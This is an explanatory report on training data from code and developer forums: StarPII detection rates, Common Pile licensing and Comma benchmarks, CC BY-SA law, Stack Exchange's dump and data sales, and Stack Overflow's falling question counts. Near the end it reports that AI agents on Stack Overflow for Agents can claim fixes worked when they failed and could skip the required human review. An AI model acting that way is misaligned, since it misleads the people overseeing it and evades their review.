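Programmers sometimes publish passwords by accident, along with the keys that give a program access to an online service. To find these and other personal data, BigCode trained a detector called StarPII. Li and colleagues had 1,399 paid workers in 35 countries mark personal data in 12,000 pieces of source code, each about 50 lines long. They trained the detector on about two thirds of these and tested it on the rest:

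| Type of data | Share of real cases found | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| Names | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| Passwords | 96.0% | 70.9% |
| IP addresses | 93.9% | 90.1% |
| Keys | 80.8% | 62.4% |
| User names | 74.8% | 52.2% |

The detector worked very well for e-mail addresses but missed about one key in five, and keys are among the most dangerous things to leave in a public dataset. Almost four in ten of the strings it identified as keys were not keys, so the pipeline also damages some harmless code. Still, the detector was a clear improvement on BigCode's earlier search patterns, which found only about half of the keys, both in this test and in an earlier one for SantaCoder.

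The figures may overstate performance on names. After the test, Li and colleagues added rules to reduce false alarms, one of which ignores any name without a space. The full name "Maria Lopez" would be removed from a post, but the "Maria" in "Thanks, Maria" would stay.

The detector was tested only on source code. Posts also contain greetings, signatures and pasted error logs, and the detector could do better or worse on these. Lozhkov and colleagues applied it unchanged to issues and Stack Overflow posts, and report no separate test.

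Their account of user names is also unclear. They say that StarPII removed user names and that they followed the first StarCoder's procedure without modification. But Li and colleagues had dropped user names from that procedure because the detector was so poor at finding them. Replacing participants' names with numbers does not depend on the detector, since GitHub and Stack Overflow record who wrote each post. It is unclear whether StarPII removed other user names, such as maria82 in Tom's answer.

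Later projects have inherited these strengths and weaknesses. StarCoder's training data made up 7% to 12% of the data in each stage of EngGPT2's pretraining, and Ciarfaglia and colleagues relied on the people who originally compiled the data to remove personal information. A key that the detector missed in 2023 could therefore have ended up in a model from 2026.

Hugging Face also used StarPII for the training edition of The Stack v3, which came out in 2026. A second edition contains the files as they were on GitHub, and Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns that they may include e-mail addresses, passwords and keys. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, The Stack v3 contains only source code and notebooks, without issues or pull requests. Forum posts can get into it only when someone has copied them into a file.

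## The Common Pile: what an open licence permits

StarCoder 2's developers trained on Stack Overflow posts without discussing the licence, whereas the researchers who built the Common Pile v0.1 chose their material by licence. They came from the University of Toronto, Hugging Face, the non-profit EleutherAI and other organisations, and in June 2025 they released about eight terabytes of text and code from 30 sources. They wanted to know whether a good language model could be trained on only openly licensed and public-domain text. They also had a practical reason, since copyright complaints had forced earlier training sets such as the Pile offline.

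*The Common Pile v0.1* counts a licence as open if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. CC BY-SA qualifies, as do CC BY, which requires credit but not share-alike, and software licences such as MIT. Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations do not qualify.

### Forums in the collection

The team trained two models, called Comma, on a cleaned version of the collection. The table shows how the team treated four sources of developer discussion and how much of the first Comma model's training text came from each.

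| Source | Included? | Reason | Documents after cleaning | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | yes | CC BY-SA | 31.0 million | 13.5% |
| GitHub issues and pull requests | some | repository has an open licence | 23.4 million | 6.1% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | yes | public domain | 0.2 million | 0.8% |
| Hacker News | no | no open licence | none | none |

Forums and chat logs made up a fifth of the training text, partly because the team repeated each of these sources six times. This was the maximum, which the team reserved for sources that had given good results when it trained a small model on each one alone, and for small sources it assumed were good.

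The export tool that replaced Stack Exchange's freely available dumps in 2024 left out many questions that were still on the site, and provided no data for sites that had closed, such as the one about Windows Phone. The Common Pile therefore used dumps that volunteers uploaded in December 2024, and filled the gaps from the last official release in July.

For GitHub, the team assembled 177 million threads from 19 million repositories and looked up each repository's licence. About 10 million repositories passed the licence check, but they supplied only 30.3 million threads before cleaning. The paper does not explain why about half the repositories account for only about a sixth of the threads. The published set, Common Pile's *github_archive*, comes with a separate 1.85-gigabyte file of licences.

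GitHub comments inherit the repository's licence, so someone who reports a bug in an MIT-licensed project publishes the report under the MIT licence, probably without thinking about it. The copyright notice that the licence requires people to keep usually names the project's owner, so a developer could comply fully without crediting the person who wrote the report.

Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers. A copy of its comments is available on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, but the Common Pile team did not trust the licence information there. An earlier collection, the Open License Corpus, included Hacker News conversations even though the site has no open licence.

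### Rules against licence laundering

The team accepted a source only if it was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. This ruled out OpenAlex, a research-paper catalogue with unreliable licence data, and YouTube Commons, a ready-made set of video transcripts. Instead, the team hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own material. It dropped wikis of song lyrics or transcripts, whatever licence they displayed. If a code repository contained several licences, all of them had to be open. The team also left out text from language models trained on unlicensed data, because nobody has settled whether such text can carry an open licence.

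Much of this work was manual, because software is bad at reading licences. Developers write things like "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", or put "All rights reserved" next to "CC-BY".

These rules work much better for checking a source than for checking a single post. Stack Exchange's licence comes from the people who post there, so the site passes. Ben's answer from the earlier example would pass with it, even though Ana wrote the function. Carla's file could also pass, because the team relied on the licences detected for The Stack v2. Jahanshahi and Mockus found millions of copied files with the wrong origin in that dataset. The Common Pile paper acknowledges that some laundered material may remain.

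A licence on a whole collection can also be mistaken for a licence on the documents in it. Several large web corpora carry ODC-By, the same database licence as *OpenGitHub*. If a company published a thousand Reddit threads under it, the Reddit users would still own their comments, and a developer who downloaded the set would get no permission from them. The Common Pile therefore did not treat ODC-By on a corpus as evidence that its documents were open.

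### How well the Comma models perform

The team first compared training sets by training identical small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from each. Across seven tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained on the Common Pile averaged 39.2%. Models trained on two other openly licensed collections, Common Corpus and KL3M, averaged 35.7% and 34.2%. The Pile, which contains unlicensed text, gave 38.0%, and FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of web pages, gave 42.4%. (These averages come from the seven scores in the paper, whose own averages are 1.3 to 2 points higher, without an explanation.)

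The two Comma models each have 7 billion parameters. One trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the other on 2 trillion by going through the same mixture twice. The table compares them with models of similar size that trained on unlicensed data. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and in HellaSwag the model must pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. For HumanEval and MBPP, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes.

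| Model | Training tokens | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 19.9 | 27.9 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 27.6 | 33.9 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 44.2 | 41.5 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 26.1 | 28.5 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 55.8 |
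| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 43.1 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 94.5 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 71.3 |

The team trained Comma on openly licensed text and matched 2023 models that had the same amount of training. Comma was better at code and worse at everyday common sense, probably because hobby sites and personal blogs rarely have open licences. It compares less well with Qwen3, whose developers used 18 times as much training text as the larger Comma run. That run already repeated some sources up to 16 times, so it is unclear whether enough openly licensed text exists to train a leading model.

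The results also don't show how much the forum posts helped. The team did not train a Comma model without them, and the mixture contained about as much repository code as Stack Exchange text. The paper's description of its filters does not mention decontamination, so some of the coding problems could have been in the training text.

### When the conditions of CC BY-SA apply

Comma's developers chose Stack Exchange because its licence, CC BY-SA, allows reuse. The licence also has conditions, and it is less clear whether training triggers them. They bind only developers who need the licence's permission, because the licence does not affect uses that the law already allows.

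Training normally involves copying, since developers download, clean and store the posts. Courts and policymakers have largely accepted that these copies are legally reproductions, according to Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026).

The copying may still be lawful without a licence. In the United States, it is lawful if it counts as fair use, which courts decide case by case. The European Union has two exceptions for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find patterns and other information. One covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions. The other covers anyone, including companies, unless the copyright holder has opted out in an appropriate way, such as through a machine-readable notice on a website. Both require lawful access to the material.

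*Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) concludes that a developer who can rely on the EU copyright exceptions may train on CC BY-SA works without accepting the share-alike condition.

Even if no exception applies, attribution and share-alike take effect only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, as Creative Commons explains in its guide for developers. People often misread this rule. In a July 2024 discussion preserved in Meta Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, one user thought that share-alike obliged people to publish whatever they made from the posts. Another correctly replied that share-alike only determines which licence they must use if they publish it.

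The remaining difficulty is to decide what counts as an adaptation. Version 4.0 of the licence defines it as copyrighted material that is based on the original and modifies it in a way that needs the author's permission. Szkalej and Senftleben ask whether protected parts of the original are still recognisable. Applied to a Stack Overflow answer from 2020, their analysis of EU law gives these results:

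| What a company publishes | Do attribution and share-alike apply? |
|---|---|
| A training set containing the answer | Yes, in all likelihood |
| A model trained on the answer | Probably not, unless the model contains protected parts of it |
| A reply that uses the same idea in different words and code | No, because copyright does not protect ideas |
| A reply that reproduces original parts of the answer | Yes, there is a good case for it |

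Szkalej and Senftleben think the share-alike obligation still applies to the training set, whether the licence treats cleaning the posts as adaptation or as a mere technical modification, like a change of file format. If a publisher drops the obligation, developers who train on the set might lack lawful access to the posts and so lose the benefit of the EU exceptions.

They describe a trained model as "merely a giant collection of data points and vectors" that normally contains no protected expression. The claim about protected expression is the weakest point in the argument that share-alike terms don't apply to a trained model, because models memorise some of their training text. How often they memorise Stack Overflow answers would have to be measured.

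### Creative Commons' advice and its critics

Creative Commons (2025) told developers and authors that "AI training is often permitted by copyright" and that its licence conditions therefore have limited application. In September 2026, its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* reported that a review had left this advice substantially unchanged. The guidance recommends that authors choose the most flexible licence that suits their aims, because a stricter one may hinder human readers, for instance by forbidding translations, without stopping AI developers.

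Creative Commons also describes how developers who want to be safe can follow the licences. It says they should link to the source of the training set and, where a system can connect an answer to a particular work, to that work. If they publish a model or output based on share-alike material, they should use the same licence. Creative Commons warns that these steps probably go beyond what the law requires.

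The model page for Common Pile's *comma-v0.1-1t* lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no share-alike condition, although Stack Exchange supplied more of the training text than any source except a collection of research papers. Apache 2.0 makes sense if a model is not an adaptation of its training text. Under the cautious advice, Comma would need to be under CC BY-SA.

Many contributors take a stricter view than Creative Commons. They argue that a model trained on their posts is derived from them, so its developer owes them credit and should share the model on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia under the same CC BY-SA licence, is sympathetic to this reading. It wrote that among companies that train on its content, "many may not be compliant with the letter of the Creative Commons rules". It added that a general notice to customers would not be enough, because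 everyone who receives the content must see the notice.

The stricter view is strong where a model repeats someone's code. It is weaker for ordinary answers, because no licence can extend copyright to facts or programming techniques. But contributors can reasonably object that they shared their work in return for credit, and that an assistant breaks that bargain when it gives their solution without naming them, even if doing so is legal.

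### KL3M's decision to exclude CC BY-SA

The foundation's letter was a reply to the developers of KL3M, a training collection of more than 132 million documents, mostly from governments and courts. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, put every source through three tests:

1. Was the material free of copyright from the start, like most US federal documents?
2. If not, has it since entered the public domain?
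3. If not, does its licence give sufficiently unrestricted rights to train a model?

CC BY-SA always fails the third test. Bommarito and colleagues believe that share-alike would force a developer to release the model under the same licence, and that nobody can reasonably meet the attribution requirement. They accept CC BY only where attribution is manageable, for example when a single institution such as the European Union is the author of all the material.

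They also argue that ignoring a licence can be a breach of contract even if fair use excuses the copying. US courts disagree about when copyright law overrides such claims, but a survey they cite of 279 cases found that the prevailing approach is to let the claims proceed. The argument is stronger for a website's terms of use, which may forbid scraping or AI training outright, than for CC BY-SA, whose conditions don't apply to fair use.

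Excluding CC BY-SA simplifies a developer's legal position but rules out Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. KL3M's low score in the comparison of small models probably has more to do with its narrow range of sources than with its rule on share-alike, since Common Corpus accepts CC BY-SA and scored only 1.5 points higher.

### Crediting a dataset and crediting an answer

Anyone who redistributes Stack Exchange posts can credit their authors by keeping the attribution data that came with them. According to a licence notice on a copy of the dumps at Hugging Face, each post belongs to its authors and editors, who are identified in the data. Readers can then see who wrote a particular post, whereas a list of millions of names would be of little use to most of them.

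Once a model has learned from the posts, that link is gone. The model's parameters combine the effects of the whole corpus, and it does not look up the posts when it answers. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) also points out that it is hard to measure how much one text affected an answer, and that the same information often appears in many places.

One way to define the influence of a post z on an answer y is to compare a model trained on the whole corpus D with one trained on the corpus without that post:

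influence(z, y) = log P(y | trained on D) − log P(y | trained on D without z)

A large positive value means that the post made the answer more likely. Measuring this value directly would take a new training run for each post, and the Common Pile has 31 million threads from Stack Exchange alone, so researchers approximate it. Even the exact value can be misleading when posts repeat each other. If ten people posted the same solution, removing one post would barely change the model, so each author would seem to have had almost no influence, although together they may have determined the answer.

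A developer could instead search the corpus for passages that match the answer. Bommarito and colleagues expect such a system to be expensive and to produce false matches and miss real ones. It would also credit the person whose copy is in the corpus, who could be Carla in the case of Ana's date function.

An assistant can credit its sources much more easily when it searches the web before it answers, because it can link to the pages it used, but anything it adds from training still goes uncredited.

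### Permission and consent

A programmer who posted an answer in 2012 gave everyone permission to reuse it under certain conditions. The licence covers use "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised", which is broad enough to include a training corpus, but the programmer could not have anticipated today's chatbots. *The Common Pile v0.1* also distinguishes between what a licence permits and what the author anticipated, and describes using openly licensed text as a first step towards ethical data collection.

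According to Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (April 2026), some authors are happy for AI developers to use their work, others are not, and many are somewhere in between. CC BY-SA gives them no way to express these preferences. Authors cannot add a ban on training and still call the result a Creative Commons licence, because the organisation's policy forbids extra restrictions.

Szkalej and Senftleben suggest that authors could use the EU opt-out to bargain, by reserving their rights and then allowing training only if the developer agrees to share the model on the same terms. This is hardly practical for someone who writes on Stack Overflow, because the company controls the site's code and an individual author has no obvious way to attach a machine-readable notice to one answer.

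Creative Commons is developing a separate tool, CC Signals, for stating how AI developers may use a work. It began as a set of voluntary preferences, but respondents to the proposal objected that developers could ignore unenforced preferences. The organisation has since widened the project, and in September 2026 it still described the tool as forthcoming. For anyone who wants no AI use of a work at all, Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* says the only guarantee is not to share it. That advice comes too late for the programmer from 2012, because the licence is irrevocable and the answer is already in every copy of the dump.

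## Stack Exchange: from free download to paid licence

The company that runs Stack Exchange can decide how easily anyone gets new copies of its users' posts, though a programmer who posted an answer in 2012 cannot withdraw it from the copies that already exist. From 2009 the company published the posts as a free data dump. Since 2023 it has put the dump behind a login, blocked many crawlers and built a business selling the same posts to AI developers. Over the same period, people have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow.

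### The dump that went missing in 2023

On 28 March 2023, a database engineer at Stack Overflow switched off the job that uploaded the dump to the Internet Archive every three months. The engineer, who posts as AMtwo, later wrote that the order came from the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar. Three weeks afterwards, Chandrasekar told *Wired* that AI companies should pay sites like his for their data, but the company did not mention the dump. Users noticed on 7 June that the new dump had not appeared. According to *The data dump diversion*, a history by former employee jlericson, most of the company's own developers found out at the same time.

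The chief technology officer then explained that management had stopped the dump until it could "put guardrails in place" against companies building language models. Users and the company's engineers protested. Within days the company said that it would resume the uploads and that it did not intend to restrict or charge community members, researchers and other responsible users.

jlericson also published an internal message in which the vice president of community wrote that AI developers were reusing the posts in ways that violated "the spirit (if not the letter)" of the Creative Commons licence. This is a more cautious claim than the public talk of misuse, because it allows that the developers may have kept to the licence's terms. The pause could not have achieved much in any case. ChatGPT's knowledge at the time ended in September 2021, and a developer who wanted newer posts could still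 collect them from the web pages.

### The OpenAI agreement and the protests

By 2024, the company was selling access. It announced partnerships with Google in February and with OpenAI on 6 May. According to OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024), OpenAI would use OverflowAPI, a paid feed of the site's posts, to improve its models, and would show Stack Overflow answers in ChatGPT with attribution. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models in its own AI products.

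ChatGPT can credit an answer that it looks up, but it cannot trace what it learned in training to particular authors. Staff told users that credit was non-negotiable and that the company's partners had agreed to give it as the licence requires. OpenAI is probably training on the posts, since Stack Overflow advertises OverflowAPI for training and fine-tuning language models, although one contributor reasoned from the staff's assurance that it could not be. Only the contract could confirm this, and neither company has published it. The credit promised in the announcement is also to "the Stack Overflow community", whereas CC BY-SA requires credit for the individual author.

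Some contributors protested by defacing their own posts. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) describes one who deleted 1,192 characters from a post and another who replaced the text with a string of h's. Others changed their user names to announce that they no longer fed AI. Moderators restored earlier versions of many of the posts, and the site suspended some of the protesters.

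The sabotage was unlikely to keep the posts out of training data, because the site stores earlier versions and older dumps already contained the text.

Scholtz and colleagues, three of whom work at the University of Galway, followed the network's discussions of its own policies from April 2023 to July 2025. Their method, netnography, adapts ethnographic fieldwork to online communities. They read the discussions as they unfolded and interviewed nobody. They concentrated on the responses to four announcements, all of which got more votes against than for:

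| Announcement | Views | Votes for minus votes against |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 |
| ChatGPT integration | 23,820 | −216 |
| 2025 Developer Survey | 13,306 | −131 |

The announcements drew 328 related posts. The researchers closely analysed 81 of these, all by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, which the site awards mainly for well-received posts. They identified five themes, and topic modelling of all the posts produced similar ones. Reactions were 84% negative on autonomy (control over how others use one's work), 98% on attribution, 99% on compensation, and 100% on both representation in the company's decisions and trust. In one comment, which had a net score of 314, a user asked what contributors got for curating a data set for a corporation worth billions.

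These percentages describe people who cared enough to write on a policy forum, and only about 9% of active users have that much reputation. Most people who viewed the announcements did not vote. But the voting rules do not explain the negative scores, because voting against a post requires more reputation (125 points) than voting for one (15 points). The study cannot show that the agreements drove anyone away, and Scholtz and colleagues do not claim that it does.

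### A login, a promise and a list of crawlers

On 12 July 2024, the company announced that it would stop uploading the dump to the Internet Archive and offer it only through its own sites, to logged-in users. In the statement quoted by heise, users must agree to use the file only for themselves and for projects that do not involve training language models. If they distribute it for such training, the company may refuse them future dumps.

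Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. On 10 December 2024, Stack Exchange began using its file to ask all crawlers to stay away unless the network company Cloudflare had verified them. A Stack Exchange director who posts as elo announced the change and said that AI developers were taking posts without giving credit or anything else in return. Scraping had grown by a million requests a day over the previous year.

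Another member of staff reported 3.88 million requests to Stack Overflow in a single hour. At that rate the site gets about 93 million a day, so an extra million adds only about 1%. The total volume of bot traffic is a better argument for the company, since about a quarter of that hour's requests came from unverified bots, and the employee thought most of these were scrapers.

Several contributors, including AMtwo, objected that robots.txt works only on crawlers that obey it, so the change could shut out small search engines and leave the worst scrapers untouched. Staff replied that it was one of several measures, including rate limits, and would help them identify crawlers that ignored the file. They compared the file to a "no solicitation" sign on a front door. For anyone who builds a corpus from Common Crawl, the supply of Stack Exchange pages now depends partly on a list that a third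 company maintains.

Volunteers still make the dump available for free by downloading the official files and posting them to the Internet Archive. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) holds 91.6 gigabytes of posts up to the end of 2025. In its notes, the volunteers accuse the company of inserting false data into official dumps from June 2025 onwards. They publish a list of the patterns they know of for users to filter out, and had found none of these in the December 2025 files when they uploaded them. False records could help the company trace a leaked copy, but they would also damage the provenance of the whole dump, because researchers could no longer assume that every record came from a real contributor.

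### Two licences from every contributor

Stack Overflow contributors license their posts to the public under CC BY-SA. Under the terms of service, they also grant the company a separate, perpetual right to copy, distribute and "commercially exploit" the posts. This second grant does not mention share-alike.

Contributors disagree about how much this right adds. Some read it as an independent licence that lets the company sell posts on any terms, including terms that don't require crediting the author. Others think it only lets the company keep using a post after its author has removed it, and that the Creative Commons conditions still apply. The wording supports both readings. The right covers what is "reasonably necessary" for purposes such as running the network and preventing security incidents. Selling data is not among the listed purposes, but the list begins with "for example (without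 limitation)", so the omission is only weak evidence for the narrower reading. The same terms also say that all public content must have appropriate attribution.

The date of a post may matter too. Until about 2018, the terms let the company use contributions "in order to provide the Services", a phrase that does not easily cover selling training data to another company. More than half of Stack Overflow's 24 million questions date from before 2018, so a company that relied on the broad reading would have a weaker case for most of the archive.

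CC BY-SA already lets anyone sell copies, so the company can charge money without the second grant. The grant matters only if a buyer wants to avoid the attribution and share-alike conditions.

### Can the company forbid training?

Version 4.0 of CC BY-SA bars people who share a work under the licence from adding terms that restrict what it allows. Critics cite this rule to object to the promise that downloaders must make. The company could answer that the rule does not bind it because it distributes the dump under its own separate licence, but that answer depends on the broad reading.

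Even if the answer is right, the public licence would still apply. Each post's author gives anyone who downloads the dump permission to reuse the post, and the company cannot revoke that permission. Someone who accepts the promise and then trains a model may have broken an agreement with the company, but that breach alone does not infringe the authors' copyright. The only penalty in the statement is the loss of future downloads.

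The promise is weaker still against someone who gets the file elsewhere. A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, and a person who takes a volunteer's copy from the Internet Archive has made no agreement with Stack Exchange. The Common Pile team used such a copy, from December 2024, and trained the Comma models on it. So a no-training condition can probably bind the person who clicks to accept it, but it cannot pass to later recipients along with the CC BY-SA text. jlericson knew of no court that had tested the company's position in 2023.

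### The paid product and the argument over it

Stack Overflow now sells the posts under the name Stack Data Licensing. A catalogue entry updated in May 2026, datalicenses.pages.dev's *Stack Data Licensing*, lists more than 83 million questions and answers for uses that include training and looking up answers on demand. The company says it works with leading AI labs and the largest cloud providers. Smaller customers can buy through online data markets. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange knowledge is for everyone and now available on Snowflake Marketplace* (2025) offered the posts from about 150 sites. Six days later, Stack Overflow (2025) announced a similar arrangement with the data company Databricks.

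*Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider*, aggregoctt's repost of a news story, reports that AI labs pay a blanket fee to train on the public posts. In the story, Chandrasekar would not name the clients or say how much they pay.

Anyone can get most of the text for free, so buyers are paying for current posts in a convenient format, signals from users and moderators, and less legal risk. On its sales page, Stack Overflow also promises better models. In the company's own test of 1,000 questions, fine-tuning on its data raised the share of "perfect" answers from 37.38% to 55.30% for a version of Code Llama, and from 14.13% to 31.52% for a weaker model. Some of the test questions came from Stack Exchange, which favours a model fine-tuned on the same kind of post. The company does not report whether it removed the test questions from the training data, so contamination could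 account for part of the gain.

Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* argues that AI developers should pay because they profit from a site they did not build and their products keep readers away from it. It adds that the company can invest the money in the tools contributors use and make attribution a condition of the contract. The licences work as subscriptions, so a customer who stops paying loses the right to use the data and must retrain its models without it. Outsiders have no way to check whether any customer has complied with these terms.

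The company's best argument is that CC BY-SA lets people reuse a post but does not oblige anyone to package 80 million posts and deliver them to a competitor every three months for free. Hosting costs money, and bots add to the bill.

Critics reply that the dump was part of the bargain under which people wrote for free. If the company failed or turned against its users, they could take a full copy and start again elsewhere. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder, wrote in 2023 that Creative Commons was "part of our contract with the community". A prominent member quoted by heise complained that the company was still selling the data for AI and only wanted to stop AI companies from getting it for free.

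The complaint about selling is legally weak, since contributors chose a licence that allows it. The complaint about unequal terms is stronger, because the company asks volunteers to promise not to do with the posts what its paying customers may do. Contributors also get no share of the money and cannot opt out. In the replies to elo, staff and contributors disagreed about whether training has to follow the licence's conditions.

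### Fewer questions

New training data from Stack Overflow is running out because people are posting less, a decline that has little to do with logins. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) measured how posting changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Posting was already declining, so they compared Stack Overflow with four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were programming sites for users in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly at the time.

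They used weekly data from January 2022 to May 2023 and fitted this equation, where p is a site and t a week:

log(posts) = αₚ + λₜ + β × treatedₚₜ + error

αₚ captures each site's usual level of activity, and λₜ captures anything that affected all sites in a given week, such as a holiday. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change on Stack Overflow. The estimate of β was −0.163. Since e^−0.163 is about 0.85, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts over the six months than expected from the comparison. The gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT, and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

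This is good evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the early fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a minimum, because some users of the comparison sites probably also switched to ChatGPT. The estimate for questions alone was about 10% and was less certain.

The site lost good posts as well as poor ones. Votes on new posts hardly changed, and posting fell by about 22% among people with 1 to 100 previous posts, 15% among those with more than 100 and 8% among newcomers. A study by Burtch and colleagues, which used a different method, found a sharp fall among newcomers, so the size of the fall in that group remains unsettled. Posts about popular languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which models have the most training data, fell the most.

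Since then the number of questions has collapsed. Most reports rely on a public query that counts the questions in the site's database by month. For July 2026, the query returned 1,442 questions in early August, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) reported 1,304 a week later. huizhou92's *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* gave 1,346, citing the site's API. By late October the count for July had fallen to 1,175, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

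A shrinking count is normal, because the query leaves out questions that moderators or their authors have since deleted. But deletion does not explain all the differences between the two fullest sets of figures:

| Month | Count in early August 2026 | Count in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
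| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | – | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |
| 1–24 October 2026 | – | 808 |

The figures for December 2025 and June 2026 went up. Moderators can restore deleted questions, but they are unlikely to have restored 600 from one month, so at least one of the June figures is probably wrong. The monthly changes are therefore unreliable, but the overall fall of more than 99% since 2014 is not in doubt. PPC Land counted 12,322 questions in the first seven months of 2026, about as many as people asked in two days of 2016.

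The decline began before ChatGPT. The monthly total had already fallen to 109,120 by November 2022, and many users blame strict moderation. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. Nobody can repeat the comparison with other sites for the later years, because capable models have since become available in Russia and China and have become good at mathematics.

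In late October 2026, the company's senior vice president of community published a reply, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces at length. The executive argued that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge, but did not dispute the counts. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, and developers also reported asking more advanced ones. Chandrasekar similarly said in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) that "Stack is far from dead."

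The reply is fair about the archive, which people and AI systems can go on using for years, but less convincing about new knowledge. Even if the remaining questions are harder on average, a thousand a month cannot cover every new library and version. Having fewer new questions also affects the business, because the company sells its subscription partly on continuous access to new posts.

### Posts that a model wrote

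Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it because they could harm the site and its users. Scholtz and colleagues report that the announcement's net score of 5,249 was the highest ever on the network's policy forum. They also report that moderators went on strike from June to August 2023 after the company overturned the ban without consulting them. One hundred and twenty-five moderators signed a letter supporting the strike.

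A dump records which account posted an answer but not whether a person wrote it, which is a problem for training data. Suppose a chatbot has memorised old_tom's ten lines of Python from 2016, and in 2025 a user called Dana pastes a chatbot reply containing them into her own answer. The dump will list Dana as the author, 2025 as the date and CC BY-SA 4.0 as the licence. If Tom's code is original enough for copyright, the listed author is wrong and Dana had no right to license the code. This can happen without anyone knowingly copying Tom's code.

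If the chatbot wrote something new instead, the CC BY-SA licence may have no effect. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, so a purely machine-written answer might have no owner to license it. The date would also mislead, because an answer from 2025 can repeat what a model learned from posts written years earlier.

The Common Pile team wanted to keep out text from models trained on unlicensed data, but the dump has no field that marks such text. A corpus builder could drop everything posted since the start of 2023. By PPC Land's yearly totals, that would remove only about 1.3 million questions, or 5% of the site, but it would include nearly everything people have written there about newer tools.

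### Agents writing for agents

On 10 June 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) launched a test version of a separate service, Stack Overflow for Agents. AI coding agents, which write and run code on a user's behalf, often solve the same problem over and over because each one's discoveries disappear when its session ends. The service gives them a place to share solutions:

1. An agent searches the service before it tries to solve a problem.
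2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post.
3. It shows the draft to the person in charge of it, who decides whether to publish.
4. Other agents and developers who try the solution report whether it worked.

Posts can be unsolved questions, notes on a particular fix, or reusable designs. Agents earn reputation mainly by checking other agents' posts. Each agent belongs to a person's Stack Overflow account.

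This improves on Dana's answer in one respect, because readers know that an agent wrote the post and whose agent it was. It is less clear that a person reviews every post. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that a person must approve each post before publication. The company says the same in its announcement, but the mechanism it describes is an instruction file that tells the agent to ask for review. If nothing else enforces the rule, an agent that ignores the file could publish unread text under its owner's name. An owner could also approve a draft without checking it.

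The reports on whether a fix worked have a similar weakness. Velosa, in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, points out that agents can report success when they have failed, whereas an AI company can check its own agents' work by running tests. The names of the agent and its owner also do not show where the agent got the solution, which may have come from a 2016 answer in the model's training data, a GitHub thread or the private code of the owner's employer.

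Stack Overflow offers the resulting record of failures and fixes to AI labs for fine-tuning and evaluation. Contributors disliked this plan too. Velosa found that the announcement had a score of −48 and twelve critical answers. The most popular answer asked how the company meant to make money from the plan. He also reports that the agents' posts are not under a Creative Commons licence. If so, volunteers could not lawfully republish them as they do the old dumps, and outside researchers would need the company's permission to study posts that may be used to train later models.

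## Reddit v. Anthropic and Doe v. GitHub: two lawsuits over scraped posts and code

Stack Exchange has used logins, crawler rules and subscriptions to control what AI companies do with its users' posts. Reddit instead sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, in June 2025 for collecting posts without permission. In an older case, Doe v. GitHub, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in November 2022 over code the programmers had published on GitHub.

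| | Reddit v. Anthropic | Doe v. GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Who is suing | the platform | programmers who published code |
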